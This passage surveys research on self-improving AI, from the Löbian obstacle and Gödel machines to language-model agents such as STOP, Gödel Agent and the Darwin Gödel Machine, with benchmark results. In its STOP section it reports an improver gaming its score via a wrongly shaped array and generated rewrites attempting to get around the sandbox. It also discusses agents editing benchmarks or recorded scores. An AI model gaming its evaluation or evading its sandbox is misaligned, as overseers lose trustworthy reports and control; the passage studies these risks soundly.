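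The program could still check the new version case by case. If the tank has one sensor with ten possible readings, the program can run the new version on all ten and check the proofs it finds. Each valid proof shows that opening the valve is safe for that reading, so the program does not need any general statement about T. But with 100 such sensors, it would have to check 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of readings. This approach also requires the old program to do all of the new one's reasoning in advance, which removes most of the benefit of building a faster program. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, discusses the general problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

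*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) derives the obstacle for an expected-utility maximizer that makes one observation and takes one action. A fallback policy specifies a default action, which might be to do nothing. A suggester can propose another action if it supplies a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if it verifies the proof, and otherwise takes the default. It can therefore use a clever but unreliable suggester without harm, provided that the theorems of T are true.

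The suggester can also propose rewriting the agent. If the new agent has the same design and its fallback policy is known to be at least as good as the old one, the old agent needs to prove only that the new agent will do at least as well as the new fallback. When the new suggester fails, the new agent takes the default action and so does exactly as well as its fallback. When the new suggester succeeds, it has a proof in T that its action is at least as good as the default, and the old agent again has to infer that the claim is true from the fact that T proves it.

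By Löb's theorem, adding this step to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent. T would then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, whatever the fallback was.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares give a second argument against letting an agent rely on its own future reasoning, one that does not depend on the details of formal proof. In their example, an agent's goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code.

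The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it is fine to do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids this trap because it cannot prove that ZFC's theorems are true. It fails to justify waiting, so it takes its default action, which is to press the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. A way around the obstacle has to let agents approve good successors without letting them put off a task forever.

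### Does the obstacle apply to a Gödel machine?

Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. They find a difficulty with each side of the inequality in the target theorem.

The first concerns the value of switching. If the new software is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the old machine cannot prove those axioms consistent. It could therefore accept only successors with weaker axioms, which they consider undesirable.

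The second concerns the value of not switching. A machine that keeps its present software continues to act on proofs, and it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it could prove a target theorem for any program, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine therefore cannot rule out that waiting would turn out extremely well. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than not switching.

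This conclusion is too broad. The machine that deletes its proof searcher to press a lever at every step is a counterexample. Its new program does not act on proofs, so the first difficulty does not arise. If each step can bring at most one reward and the switch is quick enough, no later rewrite can recover the presses lost by waiting. The machine can prove this without assuming that its axioms are consistent.

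Rewrites that keep a proof searcher are harder to justify. Schmidhuber gives doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines as an easy case, but even this is risky. If the axioms yielded a proof in favour of a harmful rewrite, the faster searcher would find it sooner, and the machine would do worse. To rule this out by a general argument, the machine has to show that what it proves about rewrites is true. Limited resources do not remove this difficulty, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

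Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by saying that the first proof already covers them. This correctly describes what a proof of the target theorem would establish, but the Löbian obstacle concerns whether the machine can find such a proof. Theorem 4.1 is compatible with the obstacle because it covers only rewrites that the machine has proved useful. Fallenstein and Soares add that the machine may be unable to prove that even some small, obviously safe changes are useful, and that the obstacle especially affects changes that keep the machine improving itself by proof.

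In his announcement, Yudkowsky also called Schmidhuber's rule for when to swap programs "underspecified". He thought that requiring the best possible action was not feasible for a machine with limited computing power, and that accepting any action above some threshold was too weak a rule.

### Chains of formal systems

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each agent to use a weaker system than the agent that built it. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the step that was missing in the valve example. That successor can approve an agent that uses T₅, and so on. The chain ends after seven rewrites, because an agent that uses T₀ cannot justify another successor in this way.

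A designer could start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ instead. For a machine with a known maximum number of steps, a long enough chain would cover every rewrite it had time to make. But the number of rewrites is still fixed in advance. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, staying the same also counts as choosing a successor, so the agent could use up the chain without improving. They do not consider a long chain a satisfactory solution.

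Fallenstein also found an infinite chain of sound systems that runs in the other direction, where each system proves that the next is right about certain statements. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₃, and so on without end. The procrastination paradox does not arise here, because a sound system never proves that a button will get pressed if no agent ever presses it.

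The limitation is that a statement must have the form "for every number n, some property holds", where a computer can check the property for each n separately. "Up to time n, the AI does not destroy the world" qualifies in a computable environment. "Someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no single check could show it to be false.

A comparison of total utilities does not obviously have the required form either, so Fallenstein and Soares rewrite it using discounting, in which later rewards count for less. For example, suppose each step can bring a reward between 0 and 1, and the rewards count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After three steps, all later rewards together are worth at most 1/8. If the proposed action has earned 0.5 by then and the fallback has earned 0.7, the proposed action can reach at most 0.625, so it is worse. The proposed action is at least as good as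 the fallback if no such check, after any number of steps, shows it to be worse. This condition is a statement about every number of steps, and a computer can perform each check.

This allows an unlimited series of justified rewrites, but only for an idealised agent that has a complete mathematical definition of its expected utility and a computable utility function that discounts the future. Fallenstein and Soares describe both chains as partial solutions and leave a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

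### Reasoning with probabilities

A person can trust a calculator without having proved that it never makes mistakes. Similarly, an agent might assign a high probability to its successor's conclusions without proving them all true. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason this way. He did not show that such agents would approve similar successors.

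The best-known method of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market, set so that no trader running a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. As a result, the method has a kind of trust in its own later probabilities. In the long run, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more.

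These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the published algorithm is far too slow to use. They also cover only beliefs, so an agent that trusts its later beliefs still needs a rule for deciding whether to build a particular successor. Nine years later, Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all possible observations in advance.

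Probabilities bring back some of the problems that proofs were meant to avoid. A small chance of error in each approval accumulates over many rewrites, unless the errors are strongly related. Yudkowsky also noted that probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic, meaning that a new fact can weaken a conclusion that earlier facts supported. An agent can accept a valid proof from a suggester it does not trust, because the proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, but a probabilistic argument from that suggester might mislead by omitting facts. Probabilities do not automatically prevent the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues had it in almost the same form.

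Readers disagreed about how much the work mattered for real AI. Yudkowsky accepted that the formal agents were very unlike a realistic one, and compared the work to describing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. He argued that such a description does not produce a chess computer like Deep Blue, but that someone who can't give it does not yet understand the problem. One commenter on the announcement objected that an AI could follow any of a vast number of designs, so the chance that work on one particular model would be relevant seemed tiny. According to the commenter, one could equally model self-improvement on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts its own weights. Yudkowsky replied that the first precise model of a problem is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it lacks.

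Language-model agents that developers have built since 2023 support the commenter's doubts in one respect. They accept changes to themselves based on tests, so Löb's theorem does not stop them. But they also lack the protection against accumulating errors that Yudkowsky wanted from proofs.

### Steunebrink's self-reflective language

The first papers on building a Gödel machine dealt with programming and mostly set these questions aside. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* at a conference, and the group followed it in 2012 with *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*. Steunebrink described the state of the project in a 2013 MIRI interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

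His design calls the problem solver the Solver and the proof searcher the Searcher. It adds a Scheduler, which divides the computer's time between them. The Searcher can read and modify all three. Because the Scheduler is a separate program, the Searcher has specific code to edit when it changes how time is divided.

Most modern programming languages deliberately hide a program's inner workings from the program. This prevents many errors, but a Gödel machine needs access to those workings. Steunebrink therefore built a system called Sleight. It consists of a compiler, which translates programs from the language Scheme into Sleight code, and a virtual machine, which is a program that runs this code as a computer would.

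Code running in Sleight can inspect and change the virtual machine's internal registers. These include the values of all variables and the call stack, which records the functions in progress and where each should resume. Sleight stores all code in variables, so a program can also read and rewrite its own source code as it runs. A program can easily disable itself this way, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the virtual machine. The virtual machine therefore serves much the same purpose as the hardware in Schmidhuber's design.

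Steunebrink also wanted programs to control when they inspect themselves. He imagined a machine that gets full access to its own registers at 2 a.m. every night, and so can change anything but has to wait until then. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to examine itself.

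Another difficulty is that the program interpreting the code has a state of its own. To inspect this state, a program seems to need a second interpreter that runs the first, then a third that runs the second. Earlier researchers called this a "reflective tower", in theory an infinite one. Sleight instead uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved states. It goes up a level by taking a state off the stack and continuing from there, and goes down a level by saving its current state on the stack. Steunebrink called the result a "reflective bungalow". Storing states in a stack dates from the 1980s, and he added the fine-grained interruptions.

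By default, Sleight pauses a process while another examines it. It can also let the process continue, in which case a program that inspects itself changes the state it is inspecting. Steunebrink compared this to watching a live scan of one's own brain while being able to alter any connection in it. Theorem provers usually assume that the data they reason about does not change, so a changing state is a problem for them, as Schmidhuber had already found with the state2theorem instruction.

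Steunebrink distinguished in-vivo changes, which a program makes to itself as it runs, from ex-vivo changes, which it makes to a copy. The research on tiling agents concerns ex-vivo changes, because the agent builds a successor. A program that damages itself may be unable to undo the damage, and a program that builds a flawed but powerful successor may be unable to stop it.

### What was missing

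In 2013 Steunebrink thought the technical problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time was solved, but the proofs were not ready. He was still encoding Sleight's operational semantics, the exact rules for what each instruction does, inside a program that Sleight itself would run. A Gödel machine needs these rules as axioms before it can prove anything about its own behaviour. He told MIRI that the rules were extremely simple, but he listed Löb's theorem among the possible theoretical hurdles that remained.

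He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They would have to prove statements about code that was running at the time, had limited time and memory, and contained the prover itself. He reported no case in which the system had proved a rewrite useful and then carried it out.

Sleight shows that the self-access Schmidhuber assumed is practical on ordinary computers, but it provides no evidence about whether a proof searcher would find a useful rewrite in a reasonable time. That was already the main doubt about the Gödel machine in 2003.

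Steunebrink was not very optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for the results. He expected people to spend a lot of time interacting with their AI systems, testing them much as schools test children and correcting them where necessary. This is close to Turing's plan for a child machine. Steunebrink said he was hedging his bets by also working on AERA, a system designed to grow through experience.

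### AERA

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber are among the paper's thirteen authors. AERA starts with a small "seed" of code and knowledge from its designers and builds models of its environment and itself as it gains experience.

The name lists three properties. The system is autocatalytic because its components create and maintain one another. It is endogenous because its behaviour comes from its own operation and goals. An outsider can give it instructions, but the system evaluates them using what it knows, as a person would. It is reflective because it can analyse and rewrite its own structure.

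AERA constantly adds and removes components as a side effect of normal operation, with no separate step for approving a rewrite. It learns new components and discounts those that perform poorly. For example, one component might predict that a speaker who pauses for half a second has finished. If the prediction keeps failing, the system relies on the component less and may eventually delete it. The success-story algorithm, which also judged changes by results, could keep a useless change that came just before a run of easy rewards. AERA is less likely to make this kind of mistake because it judges each component by its own performance, though it may undervalue a component that helps only indirectly.

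AERA's assumptions make proof search hard to use. Nivel and colleagues assume that the environment is too complex to describe in advance and may enter states that neither the system nor its designers have observed. A Gödel machine would have only weak or unreliable axioms about such an environment. AERA must also learn, plan and direct its attention at the same time, because it cannot wait to finish learning before it acts. Its knowledge is incomplete, uncertain and sometimes inconsistent. With inconsistent knowledge, a machine that accepted any change with a proof could accept any change at all, because contradictory axioms prove every statement.

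For the same reasons, Nivel and colleagues expect only a best effort from AERA, given its knowledge and the computing power and time available, and do not claim that it behaves optimally. They also exclude tasks that require strict determinism, since AERA may respond differently to the same situation after learning something new.

Nivel and colleagues permanently bar AERA from changing how it manages its motivations, because such changes might let it escape its designers' constraints. A Gödel machine, by contrast, may replace even its utility function if it finds a proof that justifies the change. AERA's restriction needs no proof, but it protects only the system's goals. AERA could still break a constraint by mistake if its model of its environment were badly wrong.

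Nivel and colleagues built a prototype that learned to take part in real-time dialogue with people through more than one channel of communication. It learned by observation while it was running. Steunebrink's Gödel machine project had no comparable result in 2013. However, AERA's designers allow it to use ready-made subsystems for well-defined jobs such as speech recognition and machine vision, so such a system does not have to learn everything from its seed.

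Nivel and colleagues describe the growth of AERA's models as recursive self-improvement. AERA learned to hold a conversation, which is good evidence that it can learn a complicated skill from a small amount of initial code. To show that the improvement was recursive, an experiment would also have to show that what AERA had learned made it better at learning. For example, it could give AERA a series of equally difficult new tasks and measure whether it mastered the later ones faster than a fresh copy did.

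## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code, 2023–2025

From 2023, researchers built self-improving programs around language models. These programs tested changes to their code instead of proving that the changes were useful. Four of them are the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), Gödel Agent, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. All four change the scaffold but not the foundation model's weights. None has a proof searcher, although two are named after the Gödel machine.

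Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that without restrictive assumptions nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will help. Their example is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The value of a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a new tool for running tests, depends on the model's training and on the tasks, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has the axioms a proof would need about how billions of weights respond to the new tool, but researchers can test the change by running the agent with the tool on some tasks.

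Testing a rewrite establishes less than proving the target theorem would. A test compares the scores of two versions on a sample of tasks, without considering rewrites that might come later, and its result is uncertain. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 60 randomly chosen tasks will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, so a change that appears to add 5 points may add nothing.

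Language models also made it easier to find changes worth testing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026), a survey Schmidhuber co-wrote, points out that earlier systems had to search huge spaces of low-level code or raw weights. A language model can suggest the kind of change a programmer might, which leaves far fewer hopeless candidates. The survey also notes that changes to a scaffold are usually easier to reverse than changes to the model.

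### STOP and its seed improver

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) begins with a seed improver, a short program that improves other programs. The improver takes a program, a utility function that scores such programs, and a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best. For example, given a route planner and a function that measures route length, it would return the rewrite that planned the shortest routes.

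The improver is a program too, so it can be its own input. It then needs a utility function for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. To score an improver I, they run it on every task in a set D and average the scores of the programs it returns:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L))

Here, s is the starting program for a task, u is the task's utility function, L is the language model, and the sum covers all the tasks in D. If D contains two tasks and an improver's results score 0.6 on one and 0.8 on the other, its meta-utility is 0.7.

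In each round, the current improver works on its own code, with the meta-utility as the measure, and its output becomes the next improver:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

In STOP, the seed improver I₀ writes I₁, and I₁ then writes I₂. The recursion starts in the second round, when the rewritten improver makes the next change.

STOP has no separate check that the new improver beats the old one. The seed improver returns the version with the highest score, but its selection step is part of the code the model rewrites, so a later improver may select versions differently or badly. Only the meta-utility, the model and the loop that runs the rounds stay fixed.

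The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program is given strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the true labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%. The average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds, measured on puzzles that STOP had not used for self-improvement.

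GPT-4's prompts did not include the puzzle while it was rewriting the improver, so it could not tailor the improver to parity problems. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers from after four rounds of rewriting and tried it, unchanged, on five other tasks.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string-manipulation problem from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
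| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver did better on all five problems, though only slightly on the second. These are small algorithmic problems that a computer can score quickly, so the results do not show whether the improver would help with ordinary software.

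Most of the changes GPT-4 proposed were search strategies. The most common was beam search, which keeps several of the best attempts and builds on each. Others included genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate attempts, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse attempt early on to avoid getting stuck. Some of the proposals resembled scaffolds that researchers published after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so GPT-4 could not have copied those scaffolds, although the search methods behind them are much older.

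### How much STOP depended on the model

With GPT-3.5, the average score fell as the rounds went on, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. The model's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. One strategy, replacing random lines of a program, did little harm to the short programs that solved the puzzle but damaged the improver's longer code. When most proposals made things worse, the winner could be an improver that returned every program unchanged and so could no longer improve anything, including itself.

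Results with Mixtral, an open-weight model, also got worse, but more slowly, because many of its changes were harmless edits such as better documentation. These results fit Yudkowsky's expectation that self-improvement would be useful only once a program had some general intelligence. But they come from three models and one main task, so they do not show where a threshold might lie.

One improver, for example, raised its score by returning its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which made the scoring function report an accuracy of over 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues also used a simple text search to look for attempts to get around the sandbox, which restricts what generated code can do. They found such attempts in 0.42% of 10,000 rewrites by GPT-4 and 0.12% of those by GPT-3.5. Adding a warning to the code did not reduce the rate.

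Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also point out that an improver can get better at the tasks without getting better at rewriting itself, and the meta-utility measures only its performance on the tasks.

### Gödel Agent

In STOP, ordinary code outside the improver runs the rounds. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent change this code too. The agent keeps its methods for solving tasks and improving itself in the same runtime memory, and it can rewrite both while it runs. Steunebrink had built a special virtual machine to give programs this kind of access, but Gödel Agent uses Python, which lets a running program replace its own functions.

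The agent starts with four basic actions: reading its own code, measuring its performance on sample problems, rewriting its code, and starting another round. If new code causes an error, the agent stops that sequence of actions and carries the error message into the next round. On a mathematics test, removing this error handling lowered the final score from 64.2% to 49.4%.

With GPT-3.5 as its model, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on that test, against 28.0% for a standard prompt to reason step by step. Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed program designs new agents, scored 53.4%. On three other tests, covering reading comprehension, general knowledge and graduate-level science, Gödel Agent led Meta Agent Search by 1.5 points or less. A rewritable improvement method therefore showed a clear advantage on only one of the four tests.

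Without restrictions, the agent scored 90.6% in mathematics, mainly because it started sending questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. Yampolskiy distinguishes buying more memory from inventing a faster kind of memory, and this improvement is closer to the first.

Yin and colleagues also ran 100 self-improvement trials on the mathematics test. Performance dropped at some point in 92 trials, usually temporarily, and 14 ended with an agent worse than the original. Another four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself. A Gödel machine with true axioms would not have made these changes, but it might not have found any change it could prove beneficial.

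### SWE-bench Verified and its flaws

The other two systems are coding agents, and their best-known results come from a benchmark called SWE-bench. Each SWE-bench task is a real bug report or feature request from an open-source Python project. The agent edits the project's code, and tests determine whether the edit works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people checked to remove unsolvable tasks.

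Scores on these benchmarks rose quickly. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), an early system based on GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of SWE-bench tasks. The best systems passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. A score of about 50% in spring 2025 therefore trailed the best systems, and newer models have since surpassed the ones that produced it.

OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, but said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

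These flaws matter less for a comparison within one experiment. A faulty test lowers the scores of the original agent and its descendants alike, and a model with fixed weights has memorised no more at the end of a run than at the start. A better scaffold might still help the model reproduce an answer it has seen, which would inflate the gain. With that reservation, the scores can show what a self-improvement loop added to a particular model, but not how well current AI systems write code.

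### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), the best version of the agent so far makes the next change. It looks through the records of all earlier versions, picks an improvement and edits its own code. Every new version is then tested on the same benchmarks.

"Best" means the highest utility, which depends on cost and speed as well as the benchmark score:

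U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and the program stops any attempt after 300 seconds and halves its utility. An agent that solves a task for $2 in 120 seconds gets 0.5 for success, 0.2 for cost and 0.15 for time, a utility of 0.85. An agent that fails the same task for $1 in 60 seconds gets 0 + 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.425, half as much. Averaged over many tasks, this formula could favour an agent that gives up early, although this did not happen in the published run.

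That run lasted 15 iterations, cost about $7,000 and relied mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified started at 17%, reached 47% at iteration 9, fell to 27% at iteration 13 and peaked at 53% at iteration 14. With only 50 tasks, some of this variation is probably noise.

The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, so it soon wrote tools for editing parts of a file. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. Robeyns and colleagues caution that their five-minute limit probably lowered the first agent's score, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing. The same changes would have mattered less under the usual SWE-bench conditions.

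A second experiment, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, produced little improvement. The agent could pass questions to o3-mini, a reasoning model that scores 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, but the whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's extra reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. A scaffold seems to help most when the model lacks something ordinary code can supply, such as a good way to edit files.

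If the first ideas were poor, for example too focused on caching open files, later ideas tended to be variations on them. The Darwin Gödel Machine addresses this by also building new versions from ones that are not the best.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, released the Darwin Gödel Machine in May 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains a single agent with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each new agent comes from the following steps:

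1. The program chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It also sees the parent's code, its attempted solution, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It proposes one improvement that should help with any project and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent receives this request as an ordinary coding task and carries it out on its own code. The edited copy is the child.
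4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The staged tests in step 4 save money because the program spends the most on agents that already look strong. The acceptance rule in step 5 is unusually lenient, since a child can stay in the archive without improving on its parent or any other agent. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent.

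To choose a parent, the program gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the proportion of tasks the agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores and rises fastest around 50%. The second favours agents with few children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

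| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current leader | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 27% |
| A recent child | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 72% |
| The original agent | 20% | 9 | 0.005 | 1% |

The recent child is the most likely parent, although it scores 10 points less than the leader. Its weight will fall once it has a few children. The original agent's chance of being chosen is small but never zero, so the program can always return to an abandoned line.

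### What 80 iterations produced

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents on these tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the agents used o3-mini, and the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The best agents had better tools than the original agent, which let them view a few lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They also made several attempts at a task, took earlier attempts into account and used a model to pick the best result. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents and would have been discarded by a rule that accepted only improvements.

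The Polyglot results also show how selection can inflate a score. On the 50 tasks that the program used during the run, the best agent scored 38.0%, over 7 points more than on the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both, 14.0% and 14.2%, so the smaller set was not noticeably easier for it. The best agent was the top scorer out of dozens, so its score on the 50 tasks was probably partly luck, or its changes suited those tasks. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that the program used to choose among agents, so it may be somewhat too high.

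Zhang and colleagues compared the best agents with human-built ones. On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed-source systems. On Polyglot, the best agent scored well above Aider, an open-source coding assistant whose developer had tested it on the benchmark.

### Removing self-improvement or the archive

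Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by running the program with some of them removed. In one version, the original agent made every change, so the agents improved while the one modifying them stayed the same. Another version kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive. A third, greedy version always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does.

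| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive of earlier versions to return to, the agents made almost no progress, because one bad change made every later change harder.

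The version without self-improvement, which used a fixed improver, is the most informative about recursion. It produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, or about 60% in both cases, so most of the gain did not depend on agents getting better at changing agents. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that self-improvement contributed, and the fixed improver's progress also levelled off early.

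Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of 10 or 11 points on that benchmark is unlikely to come from run-to-run variation alone. The SWE-bench comparison is less even because the full system's run cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. All versions got the same number of iterations, but with another $12,000 the simpler versions could have tried many more changes.

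Testing accounts for much of this cost. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about $350. About half of the children could still edit code, so testing about 41 of them at this price comes to about $14,000. A full run took two weeks. Running one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs only about $5.

### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues put other models into the original and best agents, without further evolution, to test whether the changes worked only with the model that made them.

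| Benchmark | Model | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The changes carried over well on SWE-bench, especially to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Polyglot improvements also generalise across models, but gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points are weak support for this.

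Some of the agents' improvement also transferred between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The gain was smaller in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. These results suggest that the agents had not simply learned the quirks of one benchmark.

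Switching to a better model raised the original agent's Polyglot score slightly more than 80 iterations of self-improvement did. The score went from 14.2% to 32.0% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced o3-mini. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports a larger difference between an older and a newer model. Both used the same plain scaffold, which writes a solution, runs the tests and tries once more. On 145 Polyglot tasks, GPT-4o scored 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.4%. The second figure is not directly comparable with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, because Zhang and colleagues never let their agents see the results of the benchmark's tests. But it suggests that a new model can overtake the product of an expensive scaffold search within about a year.

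### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score is also better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that self-modification is a coding task, since the agent edits its own codebase. In STOP and Gödel Agent, by contrast, an agent could get better at parity puzzles or mathematics without becoming a better programmer.

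The experiments give the assumption some support. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. But the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did edit themselves. The difference must therefore depend on the choice of parents as well as on self-editing.

The assumption also covers only part of the work. Each SWE-bench task describes what is wrong, and so does the feature request that o1 writes in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent that gets better at coding will carry out these requests more reliably, but the requests still come from o1, which does not improve during the run. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do the diagnosis itself. If thinking of changes is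 harder than implementing them, as Robeyns and colleagues found with their own agent, a coding benchmark measures the less important ability.

A more direct experiment would give the original agent and the best agent the same feature requests for the same codebase, then compare the agents they produced. This would separate skill at implementing changes from the effects of the archive and of better starting code.

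### What stays fixed

A Gödel machine can rewrite everything except its hardware, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite only the code of its coding agents. It cannot change:

- the weights of the language models
- the rules for keeping agents in the archive
- the formula for choosing parents
- the benchmark and the staged tests.

Zhang and colleagues limited what the Darwin Gödel Machine could change about itself, partly for practical reasons. Training a foundation model takes a lot of computing power, so they left having the program train its own model for future work. They also postponed letting it change its archive and selection rules. They suggest that the tasks could evolve with the agents, so that a single fixed benchmark no longer defines improvement.

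Some of the limits also protect the experiment. The agents run in a sandbox under strict time limits, and the archive records the ancestry of every version, so people can trace a change to its origin. An agent that could edit the benchmark or its own recorded score could become a favoured parent without writing better code, much as EURISKO's heuristic H59 raised its own worth. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps its human-written formula for choosing parents fixed across generations. That limit is harder to justify as protection for the experiment, because a bad formula would mostly slow the search, and later systems let agents edit more of the improvement procedure.

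## Letting agents rewrite the improvement procedure, 2025–2026

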